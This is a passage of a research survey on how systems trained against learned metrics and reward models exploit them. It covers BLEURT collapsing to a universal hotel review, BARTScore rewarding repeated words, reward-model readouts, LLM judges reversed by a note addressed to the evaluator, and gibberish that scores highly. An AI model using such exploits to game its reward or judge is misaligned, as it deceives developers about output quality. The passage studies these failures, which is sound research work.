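On the English-to-German test set, the system trained on BLEURT gave the same German sentences for many different source sentences. The most frequent output appeared 689 times in 3,003 translations. It begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent") and goes on to praise the staff, then the location and the staff again. The second most frequent output appeared 386 times and differs from the first only in one capital letter. Together, the two account for 36% of the translations.

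The text isn't even good German. It contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that comes out roughly as "helphelpful", and it is padded with abbreviations for "or" and "if applicable". Yet Yan and colleagues found that BLEURT scored it highly against references that have nothing to do with hotels:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| a | 0.897 |
| 123 | 0.869 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.834 |

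*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) reports an average BLEURT of 0.764 for real English-to-German translations by NLLB, a multilingual translation model. The comparison is rough because the test data differ, but the hotel review scores above that average against all three unrelated references. The review is a universal adversarial output, and nothing in a regression formula rules out such outputs.

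A universal output also has an advantage during training. The system uses the same weights for every source, so a change that makes the hotel review more probable for one source tends to make it more probable for others. The review can score highly for every source in the training data, whereas a correct translation scores highly only for its own source. Once the review begins to appear among the twelve candidates, it could therefore spread quickly to other sources.

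The table shows how much the result depended on the direction. It gives the percentage change in each metric and the step at which BLEURT peaked.

| Trained on BLEURT | BLEURT | BERTScore | BARTScore | COMET | Peak at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | −435.0 | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0 | −95.1 | +2.4 | −349.4 | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2 | −21.4 | +1.1 | −8.0 | 1,400 |
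| German–English | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | +2.6 | 100 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7 | −0.8 | −1.9 | +12.0 | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3 | −0.6 | −2.2 | +1.0 | 250 |

A fall of more than 100% means the score ended up below zero. In practice, BERTScore goes below zero only when it is rescaled.

In training for translation into English, BLEURT and COMET rose together, and BLEURT stopped rising within 550 steps. In the two collapses, BLEURT kept rising for thousands of steps. Such a long rise may be a warning sign, because a system that has already finished likelihood training has limited room for real improvement.

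BARTScore would have been poor at detecting these failures. It rose slightly in the Chinese collapse, while BERTScore and COMET fell below or close to zero. BLEURT was better at detecting the failures caused by training on BARTScore. When Yan and colleagues trained on BARTScore, BLEURT fell by 45% to 80% in the five translation directions that collapsed.

### "Mallorca!"

The German-to-English system trained on BARTScore produced strings of a single repeated word. Its most frequent output, a string of repeated "Mallorca!", appeared 141 times in the test set, and a shorter string of the same kind appeared 137 times. These counts are lower than those for the hotel review because the system produced many slightly different strings.

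In He and colleagues' repetition test, the texts still began with a good translation or summary. Here training dispensed with the translation altogether.

In the collapsed runs, BARTScore improved by 37% and 39% for translation into English, and by between 83% and 92% for translation out of English. This difference is consistent with the two BARTScore variants used. Out of English, repetition can bring the whole score close to 0. Into English, it can raise only the reference-to-hypothesis half of the F score. For example, if both halves start at −3.0, and repetition raises that half to −0.3 while the other drops to −3.4, the average rises to −1.85. That is a gain of 38%, whereas the reference-to-hypothesis half alone would gain 90%.

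Finnish to English doesn't fit this account. It used the same BARTScore variant as the other two directions into English, but BARTScore peaked after 550 steps with a gain of only 1.2%, and BLEU fell from 38.1 to 35.1. Training on the same sentence pairs in the other direction, English to Finnish, led to a full collapse. The formula alone evidently doesn't guarantee that training will lead to the exploit. Perhaps the Finnish-to-English system never produced repetitive text among its twelve candidates.

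Yan and colleagues also trained on the hypothesis-to-reference direction alone, which they call recall. Repetition should not directly raise this score, but the system produced universal suffixes, strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score. Minimum risk training would not reinforce a suffix that had no effect on the score, so these strings probably raised it slightly for at least some sentences. This failure is milder than "Mallorca!" because the reader still gets the translation.

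### The metrics that held

BERTScore was the most stable of the learned metrics, but training on it also achieved the least. It peaked within 300 steps in every translation direction and never rose by more than 0.9%. The other metrics mostly stayed level or improved a little. They improved most in Chinese to English, where COMET rose by 6% and UniTE by 8% to 10%. BLEU barely moved when used as the reward, which Yan and colleagues expected because they had already used it to select the systems after likelihood training.

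Training against COMET or UniTE produced larger gains in the metric used, and generally raised the score on the other as well. Yan and colleagues suggest that the systems learned to produce translations close to the reference in meaning but worded differently, which would explain why BLEU scores fell. They think COMET and UniTE may be better and more robust metrics.

Freer translation could plausibly explain small losses in BLEU. It is harder to accept as the explanation for English to German, where training on the two forms of UniTE cut BLEU from 28.4 to 19.4 with one and 17.3 with the other. With the form that also reads the source, BERTScore fell by 15% and COMET by 4%. Without human ratings, we cannot tell whether these translations were freer or simply worse.

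Agreement between COMET and UniTE is also weak evidence that translations are good, because both metrics use XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that, for translation into English, COMET correlated more closely with UniTE, and BERTScore with BLEURT, than other pairs did. They attribute this to a shared underlying model within each pair. For translation out of English, BERTScore and BLEURT still had a correlation of 0.82 despite BLEURT's collapses. However, their list of metrics gives both BERT and RoBERTa for BERTScore, so BERTScore and BLEURT may use related models rather than the same one.

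A later experiment with a regression metric also avoided collapse. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* trained NLLB with xCOMET as the reward. For English to German, xCOMET rose from 94.97 with ordinary fine-tuning to 95.55, BLEURT rose from 76.35 to 76.72, and BLEU stayed at 43.1. Rewarding individual tokens raised xCOMET to 96.18 and BLEURT to 77.60 but lowered BLEU by 0.4 points.

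Newer regression metrics can still fail badly when they score translations without a reference (quality estimation). In *Mending the Holes* (2026), a system trained only on a quality-estimation reward wrote 92.43% of its translations in the wrong language.

### Two explanations

Yan and colleagues attribute BLEURT's universal translations to bias in its training data, and BARTScore's to the generation-probability paradigm.

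For BLEURT, the researchers found many hotel reviews with similar wording in the English–German training data, such as "The room was clean and comfortable." Frequent sentences become easy for a translation system to produce, whatever the source. The researchers suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize the hotel review for a related reason. The data for training metrics come from translation corpora, they say, and BLEURT's developers added a large amount of synthetic data, which can amplify such patterns.

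In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German sentences, then trained a German-to-English system on these pairs and 160,000 normal ones. When they gave the system 21 German sentences it had never seen, it translated eight of them as exact copies of sentences from the training data. A system trained on clean data made no such errors.

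Raunak and colleagues also found that machine-generated training data makes the problem worse. Their detector flagged 41 suspect pairs in a set of human translations. When a system trained on that clean set retranslated the same sources, the detector flagged 120 pairs. When the training data also included the 21 repeated sentences, the detector flagged 688.

The part about BLEURT itself is less certain. Yan and colleagues didn't retrain BLEURT on more balanced data to check whether the hotel review would lose its high score. The original BLEURT's synthetic pairs came from Wikipedia, which is unlikely to contain hotel reviews. The translation data also contain an English counterpart for each German review, yet German-to-English training on BLEURT did not collapse, so the reviews' frequency in those data can't be enough to cause the collapse. BLEURT may have learned from fewer rated translations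 in German, Chinese and Finnish than in English, which would leave its scores less constrained in those languages.

Yan and colleagues compare the repeated words seen with BARTScore to the output of translation systems at the very beginning of likelihood training. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) followed systems through this phase in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*. During the first 500 steps, every word piece their English-to-Russian system produced was one of the ten most frequent. The output then changed from repeated tokens to frequent pairs and triples, then to longer common phrases, and began to reflect the source only later. Simple language models gave these early outputs a much higher probability than they gave real translations.

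Yan and colleagues infer that metrics based on generation probability tend to score easily generated sentences highly. They take the universal suffixes as further evidence, because the problem persisted when they changed the direction of the score. They say only that the defects "may stem from the tendency of the metric modeling paradigm". The training data could also have played a part, because they influence which words are easy to repeat. The name of a holiday island, for example, would fit well in a corpus full of hotel reviews.

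### Repairs

Yan and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the BLEURT collapse, both on English to German. One mixes the ordinary likelihood loss back in:

L = λ × L_MRT + (1 − λ) × L_NLL

L_MRT is the risk, and L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, which was the loss in the first stage of training. As the share of likelihood loss increased, the damage to the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same and the regression metrics improved.

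Edunov and colleagues had earlier mixed the two losses to preserve accuracy on individual tokens. A rough calculation suggests why this also keeps the system from producing the hotel review. Suppose a working system gives each reference token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per token. A system that produces the hotel review might give those tokens a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Switching to the review would then raise the likelihood loss by 3.9 and raise BLEURT by only 0.11, from 0.74 to 0.85, so with equal weights the combined loss would increase.

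Stopping pure minimum risk training before the collapse is simpler than using the mixed loss, but the mixed loss gave more balanced results and didn't require anyone to judge when to stop. Before the collapse, pure minimum risk training had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE by more than the mixed loss did, but BLEU and BERTScore had already fallen.

The other fix was to train on two metrics at once. Yan and colleagues paired BLEURT with BERTScore, which preserved most of the BLEU and BERTScore results and raised COMET and UniTE significantly. They also paired BLEURT with COMET, which raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, or roughly 7 points, while BLEU and BERTScore held up. This was better than training on COMET alone, which had raised COMET by 13.4% and cut BLEU by 14.8%. Under either pairing, the hotel review can't get the best combined score if the second metric's score for it is low enough,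 and both BERTScore and COMET had dropped below zero in the original collapse.

To check that the repeated sentences were gone, Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the test set for which the system produced sentence i.

| Translations | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| Trained on BLEURT | 6.58 |
| Trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
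| Trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

An entropy of 6.58 corresponds to about 96 equally frequent sentences. The highest possible value for 3,003 translations is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, which requires every sentence to be different. Both pairs therefore eliminated almost all exact duplicates. But entropy only measures exact duplication, so two hotel reviews that differ in one capital letter count as different sentences. The evidence that the translations were good has to come from the other metrics.

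Minimum risk training and minimum Bayes risk decoding both steer translations towards a metric. Yan and colleagues point out that minimum risk training requires less computation when translating, because the system samples and scores candidates only during training, whereas the decoding method does so for every new sentence.

### Limits of the experiment

Yan and colleagues note two limitations. They detect defects by comparing metrics with one another, so they would miss a defect that all the metrics share. A metric may also be flawed even if training against it raises the other metrics' scores along with its own. This matters most for COMET and UniTE, because the evidence that each is free of defects comes partly from the other's scores.

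The other limitation is that all the candidates came from beam search, which favours highly probable translations and misrepresents the variety of real text. Edunov and colleagues describe random sampling as a source of more diverse candidates. Improbable tokens rarely became more probable in Choshen and colleagues' simulations, so a wider range of candidates might have uncovered exploits in the metrics where none were found.

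## One language model, three ways of reading out a score

BLEURT, BARTScore and BERTScore differ in their underlying models, training data and inputs as well as in how they read out a score, so any of these differences could explain why one fails where another doesn't. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models built from the same language model, with the same training data and loss, that differ only in how they read out the score.

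These reward models are for chat assistants, not translation. A prompt x replaces the source, the assistant's response y replaces the hypothesis, and there is no reference.

### Two reward models from the same parts

A language model predicts the next token in two stages. A large network turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of numbers much like an embedding. A matrix with one row of weights per vocabulary token then turns h into a probability for every possible next token.

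An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with a single row of weights u, called a linear head:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after the network has processed the whole prompt and response. The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. BLEURT's last layer does the same with the embedding of its marker token, then adds a constant.

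An implicit reward model keeps the matrix and computes the reward from the probability of the response:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the response's probability under the model in training, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the same model before training, and β is a fixed number. A response gets a positive reward if training has made it more probable. For example, if β is 0.01 and training doubles the probability, the reward is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. Developers get an implicit reward model as a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat assistant on preferences without a separate reward model.

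Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For both kinds of reward model, training minimises the average of

Loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both responses have the same reward and 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 2.

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models rank unseen responses less accurately than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues wanted to know why such a small difference in how the score is read out would affect accuracy.

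### How one training step spreads

For their analysis, they kept the hidden states fixed, so that training changes only the linear head or the matrix. They then calculated how one training step on the pair y⁺ and y⁻ changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′. For an explicit reward model, the change is

Δr = η × g × h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

η is the size of the step, and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The words of y′ matter only through its hidden state. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states, so a step that favours one response also favours its paraphrases.

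For an implicit reward model, each token of y′ interacts with each token of the training pair:

Δr ≈ η × g × β² × [ Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁺) h′_k · h⁺_l − Σ_k Σ_l ρ_kl(y⁻) h′_k · h⁻_l ]

h′_k is the hidden state just before the k-th token of y′, and h⁺_l and h⁻_l are the hidden states just before the l-th tokens of y⁺ and y⁻. The coefficient ρ depends on the two tokens:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + a

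Here p is the probability of the token from y′ in the training response's context, and q is the probability of the training token in the context of y′. The last term, a, measures how much the next-token distributions in the two contexts overlap. It is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other.

ρ is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially if each would fit well in the other's place. Synonyms often fit this way, so a step that rewards a word can lower the reward of its synonym.

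A made-up example shows the difference. A model can answer a question with one of four words, and in the training pair "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" the rejected one. The table leaves out the constants in front of each formula, and the prompt's hidden state is assumed to have length 1.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Hidden state | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
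|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | (0.9, 0.2) | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| no | 0.2 | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| certainly | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.3) | +0.46 | −0.20 |
| nope | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.7) | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The explicit reward for "certainly" rises because its hidden state is close to that of "yes". The implicit reward changes in the same way for "certainly" and "nope", because the training step raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no" but leaves the weights for the other two words unchanged. Those two words become less probable only because the four probabilities must add up to 1.

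Razin and colleagues proved that this continues throughout training if the hidden states stay fixed and every response is a single token. Two answers that never occur in the training data always have equal implicit rewards, so accuracy on such pairs is 0.5, the same as guessing, however informative the hidden states are. The explicit model can do better, because it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly. That direction separates the preferred and rejected hidden states in the training data by the widest gap.

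### Paraphrased answers

Real responses have many tokens, and training normally changes the hidden states too. To check whether the result still holds, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four small language models on statements that a chat assistant can agree or disagree with. They used 80 statements for training and 40 for testing. The preferred response always agreed (for example, "A truthful reply is yes"), and the rejected one always disagreed ("My judgement: never").

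Both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly when the test used the original wording. With paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training statements and 0.019 on new ones. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far below chance, so the implicit models ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The choice of sentences may have contributed, because both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses. Training would have made that word less probable at the start of a response, which would lower the reward of every paraphrased agreement. The reward would still depend on wording instead of meaning, but with only two paraphrases on each side, a single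 overlap could affect the whole test.

### The probability of "yes"

A third way to read out a score is to ask the model a question about the prompt and response, such as whether the answer is correct, and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the reward. Training raises the probability of "Yes" for preferred responses and of "No" for rejected ones.

This readout also uses a token probability, but the token is "Yes" whatever the response contains. The response affects the score only through the hidden state, as with a linear head. Razin and colleagues derived the formula for one training step and found the same dependence on hidden states. In the paraphrase test, these models also ranked every pair correctly.

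### Chat and mathematics

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using each of the three readouts. They trained separately on 2,000 pairs of general chat responses and on 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems, and ran each setup three times. The table shows the average accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Probability of "yes" | Log-probability |
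|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New solutions from the same collection | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.563 | 0.517 |

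GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and the French and Spanish translations. On the paraphrases, the linear head beat the log-probability readout in all 18 comparisons. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning, so faulty paraphrases can't explain the result.

The chat results are ambiguous evidence of sensitivity to wording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for the linear head (0.065) and the log-probability readout (0.067). Translation lowered the linear head's accuracy more, but the linear head remained more accurate. The log-probability readout was already less accurate on ordinary new responses. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, because new responses on familiar subjects also use words that weren't in the training pairs.

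The mathematics results are stronger. On one set of problems from another collection, the linear head scored 0.513 after training on chat and 0.988 after training on mathematics. With the same change in training data, the log-probability readout fell from 0.737 to 0.515, presumably because it had learned the wording of the mathematics collection it was trained on.

When the test subject differed from the training subject, the log-probability readout did as well as the linear head or better. After training on chat, it scored much higher on code (0.830 against 0.754) and on one of the two mathematics sets, and about the same on the other. After training on mathematics, it also scored higher on code, but both readouts ranked chat responses slightly worse than guessing would. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the log-probability readout's advantage to future work.

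*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell which of several styles a user has asked for, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation. A reward model with a linear head, built on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, chose the right response in 62.7% of pairs. The DPO version of Tulu 3, read as an implicit reward model, did so in 55.4%. The benchmark used finished models, so this comparison doesn't control the training data as Razin and colleagues did, but the difference is in the same direction as theirs.

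### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. Raising a response's reward also makes the model more likely to generate it, so the model seems to need to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them, and for many problems finding an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. A route is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route.

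On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route with an accuracy of 0.993, slightly above the explicit model's 0.980. But it had learned only to check routes, not to find them. When it had to write one route for each network, none was valid, even for the networks it had trained on.

The reward can provably rank every valid route above every invalid one even when the model almost never writes a valid route, because the reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. If valid routes start with a combined probability of one in a million, raising that to at most 2.7 in a million is enough to put each of them ahead of every invalid route by a margin of β.

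Two further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B tested other explanations for the gap. An implicit reward depends on the hidden states in the middle of a response, when the meaning may still be unclear, while an explicit reward normally uses only the last one. Averaging all of a response's hidden states before applying the linear head didn't remove the gap. Using the plain log-probability as the implicit reward, without π_ref, didn't remove it either. Sensitivity to particular tokens is therefore still the best-supported explanation, although Razin and colleagues expect other factors to matter too.

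### A metric that can be told the answer

UniEval used the probability of "yes" as a metric before these experiments. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built it on a T5 language model, which answers a separate question about each quality of a text. The score is

s = P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Both probabilities come from the same hidden state h, so the formula simplifies to

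s = σ( (u_Yes − u_No) · h )

where u_Yes and u_No are the matrix rows for the two words. This is a linear head with σ applied to the result, and σ doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. It makes sense, then, that Razin and colleagues found similar behaviour in the two readouts. The difference is that UniEval's weights start out as the ones T5 already uses to predict "Yes" and "No", while an ordinary linear head has to learn its weights from the ratings or preferences.

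UniEval needs no human ratings for training. For each quality, Zhong and colleagues used 30,000 training examples, half good texts and half deliberately damaged. They replaced sentences with ones from similar summaries to reduce coherence, changed names and numbers to create factual errors, and repeated, deleted or shuffled words to reduce fluency. Across four qualities of news summaries, UniEval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.474 with expert ratings, compared with 0.385 for BARTScore and 0.225 for BERTScore.

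He and colleagues tried both the self-praising text that outscored human-written summaries and a shorter one that only calls itself "a really good summary". The scores for each quality show where the praise worked.

| Quality | Human-written summary | Detailed self-praise | Short self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.777 |
| Consistency | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.756 |
| Fluency | 0.919 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
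| Relevance | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Overall | 0.864 | 0.905 | 0.838 |

Both texts are fluent English, so their high fluency scores are reasonable, but their relevance scores are not, because neither text mentions anything in the article. The detailed version, which names coherence, consistency and relevance, scored much higher than the short one on coherence and consistency.

He and colleagues were surprised, because UniEval isn't trained to follow instructions. They suspect that the language model tends to give an answer that fits the preceding text, and "Yes" fits naturally after a text containing "Answer: Yes". The training data wouldn't have corrected this, since the damaged examples were all made from real summaries and none contained self-praise.

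The linear form of the score can't fully explain this weakness, which also depends on putting the hypothesis and the question into one input and on starting from weights that predict words. Neither group tested whether the same text would also work against an ordinary linear head.

### Judges that follow instructions

A prompted LLM judge has a stronger form of the same weakness. Its input contains both its instructions and the hypothesis, and its developers trained it to follow instructions, so whoever writes the hypothesis can include instructions to the judge. BERTScore has no comparable weakness because it only compares embeddings.

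Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, measured how often this works by taking pairs of responses that a judge had ranked correctly and adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse response. The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the verdicts from four judges built on Claude and GPT models, but 77.3% of the verdicts from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

Subramanian ran the same test on 14 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, much like UniEval. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of the models, and between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. All 14 use the same kind of readout, so this range must come from other differences between the models, such as their training. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons was also a poor guide to how well a model resisted the note. Mercury-Decide, the most easily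 misled, was the third most accurate.

Comparing Qwen3.5-4B with Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size and family, comes closer to isolating the effect of the readout. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts, less than half the share it reversed for Qwen3.5-4B. But Kev-4B also had extra training for its task, so the readout may not be the reason for the difference.

Some attacks don't address the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies judges that check whether an answer is correct. It reports that near-empty answers, such as a lone punctuation mark, got a positive verdict from GPT-4o in up to 35% of cases. Reward models trained for the task were more resistant, but not immune. A full stop also fools BERTScore, but this result needs a different explanation because these judges don't match embeddings.

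Judges, like log-probability scorers, can be sensitive to surface wording. Zhou and Li phrased the same request in three ways and checked whether a scorer ranked four responses in the same order each time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a linear head, kept the same order in 58.0% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to write out a ranking, kept the same order in only 1.6%, and a much larger Qwen model in 16.3%.

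Reports from training differ on whether judges or linear heads are easier to exploit. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a system trained on a generative judge's scores, with no rules about answer format, learned to add unrelated, already solved problems to its answers. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real test fell almost to zero.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train more empathetic chat assistants, found the opposite. With a linear-head reward model, responses grew to the maximum length within a few steps, regardless of quality. This didn't happen with a generative reward model. But the paper attributes the linear-head model's preference for length to its training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout either.

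### Gibberish with high rewards

Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution about the linear head, despite its good results on paraphrases. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with linear heads on pairs of one good response and one that exploits a known weakness. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but each did poorly on at least one type of exploit. On hedge stripping, one model scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time, far worse than guessing. Larger models weren't reliably better.

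In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search beyond known weaknesses for text that leading linear-head reward models would score highly, whether or not it made sense. The search found strings of obvious gibberish, nearly all of which scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One of the reward models had ranked first on a widely used benchmark.

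Random strings of tokens scored very low, so these reward models don't reward nonsense in general. The search had to find particular patterns, which it did using only the scores. As with the toy metric for accuracy and fluency, training constrains the score only for familiar kinds of text. Paraphrases have hidden states close to those of familiar responses, but a search can also try unfamiliar text, where the score is unconstrained.

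### From ranking accuracy to exploits

Razin and colleagues measured how often a reward model ranks an unseen pair correctly, and they acknowledge that its usefulness doesn't depend on accuracy alone. Their test pairs came from fixed collections of responses, not from a search for high rewards. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that a scorer can seem more robust than it is if the search is too short.

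None of these studies ran the same search against explicit and implicit versions of one model, so it is still unclear which readout is harder to exploit. Razin and colleagues found that explicit models give the two responses in a pair scores that are further apart. On new chat responses, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Earlier work found that larger gaps make reinforcement learning more effective, which helps when the reward is right but could also speed up training towards an exploit.

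It is also unclear how far the results apply to the metrics discussed earlier. The experiments included no readout that matches tokens to a reference, as BERTScore does. BLEURT also uses a linear head, but it was trained on ratings rather than pairs.

BARTScore differs from an implicit reward model in two ways. First, it isn't trained on preferences, and the formula for how a training step affects other outputs describes only preference training. The finding that preferred words gain reward while their synonyms lose it therefore doesn't carry over directly. Second, BARTScore uses a plain log-probability instead of a ratio. This difference may matter little for paraphrases, because the gap in ranking accuracy remained without the ratio.

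The ratio could matter a great deal for exploits. An implicit reward adds up the tokens' log-ratios, whereas BARTScore takes an average, which can rise with repetition. If a repeated token has a probability of 0.9 both before and after training, its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the reward. But if training has raised a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, each repetition at those probabilities adds 0.18 × β, and the total has no fixed maximum.

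## Does the paradigm cause the difference?

Yan and colleagues suggested that BARTScore failed because of its paradigm, since a metric based on generation probability tends to give high scores to sentences that are easy to generate. To explain from this remark why some metrics broke down in training and others didn't, an argument needs four premises:

1. Every metric overrates some outputs.
2. The scoring rule determines which outputs: text close to everything for matching metrics, text that the ratings left unconstrained for regression metrics, and predictable text for generation-probability metrics.
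3. Training finds an exploit only if the system can readily produce it.
4. For generation-probability metrics, text that is easy to produce also scores high, so these metrics are the most exposed.

### Every metric overrates something

There is good evidence for premise 1. A full stop inflates BERTScore, praise for a hotel inflates BLEURT, repeated words inflate BARTScore, and COMET barely penalises a wrong year.

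There is also a mathematical reason to expect exploits. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) compared a true reward (what people want) with the proxy reward used in training. They called a proxy hackable if some change in a system's behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. They proved that when a system's range of possible behaviours is wide enough, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all those behaviours exactly as the true reward does.

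A metric can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose a source has three possible translations with qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a metric scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. One system always writes the middle translation, so its average quality is 0.5 and its average score is 0.8. Another writes the best translation 60% of the time and the worst one 40% of the time, so its average quality and average score are both 0.6. The metric scores the first system higher, although its translations are worse on average.

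The theorem covers the set of all systems that give every action some probability. Translation systems do this for every token, but a network with a fixed number of weights can't produce every combination of probabilities, and a short training run tries only a few of the combinations the network can produce. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a more encouraging theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For almost any finite set of behaviours, some useful proxy ranks them differently from the true reward, for instance by treating two of them as equal, but never prefers a worse behaviour to a better one. A flawed metric can therefore be safe for the systems that training produces, though the theorem doesn't show which metrics are safe.

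### Whether the scoring rule decides which outputs

In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) searched for exploits without deciding in advance what form these would take. They started with 40 English machine translations of each of 150 Czech sentences. A genetic algorithm then recombined the translations and replaced, added or deleted words over 300 generations.

When the search maximised a reference-free version of COMET, it turned the correct translation "Model was killed by chef" into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". This metric gave high scores to unusual words, invented names and extra adjectives, and low scores to punctuation. Such text is very different from a full stop or a string of repeated words. It also fits premise 2, because human raters have probably seen few translations with words like "molluscan".

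Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore is Unfair*, tested whether the paradigm affects another weakness, social bias. They compared pairs of hypotheses that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", using a reference that fits both equally well. For the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", the version with "she needed help" had a BERTScore of 72.5 out of 100 and the version with "he" had 53.4. For gender, scores within a pair differed on average by 7 to 21 points for the metrics that use language models and by less than 1.3 points for overlap metrics such as BLEU.

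They then changed the underlying model within each paradigm, running BERTScore on three language models, BLEURT on four and BARTScore on two. The amount of bias depended more on the paradigm than on the model. BLEURT was the most biased, and BARTScore and PRISM were the least.

BERTScore and BLEURT both ran on BERT-base and BERT-large, so the underlying model can't explain the difference between them. But BLEURT also learns from human ratings, and Sun and colleagues suspect that much of its bias comes from this training. For BARTScore, the paradigm and the model are harder to separate because it always ran on a version of BART. Its bias also came mainly from the reference-to-hypothesis direction, so two scores with the same paradigm and model can differ considerably in bias.

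Razin and colleagues provide better evidence that the readout matters, because they kept the model, data and loss the same. However, they didn't search for exploits.

One objection to Premise 2 is that metrics within a paradigm can differ more than metrics from different paradigms. Jon and Bojar counted how often their search raised the target metric while lowering UniTE, which they used as an independent check. This happened for 57 of the 150 sentences with the reference-based COMET, 113 with BLEU and 142 with the reference-free COMET. BLEU, a matching metric, falls between the two regression metrics, so whether COMET used a reference made a larger difference than the choice of paradigm. The counts are rough, because a fall of 0.001 in UniTE was enough for a sentence to be included and UniTE has flaws of its own.

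Another objection is that BLEURT collapsed only in translation out of English, although its formula is the same in every language. In an earlier paper, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) also found no collapse when they trained systems on BLEURT to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. BLEURT scores rose for all four languages. When people compared samples from three of the systems with the original translations, they preferred the new ones more often for coverage (23% against 17%) and saw little difference in adequacy or fluency.

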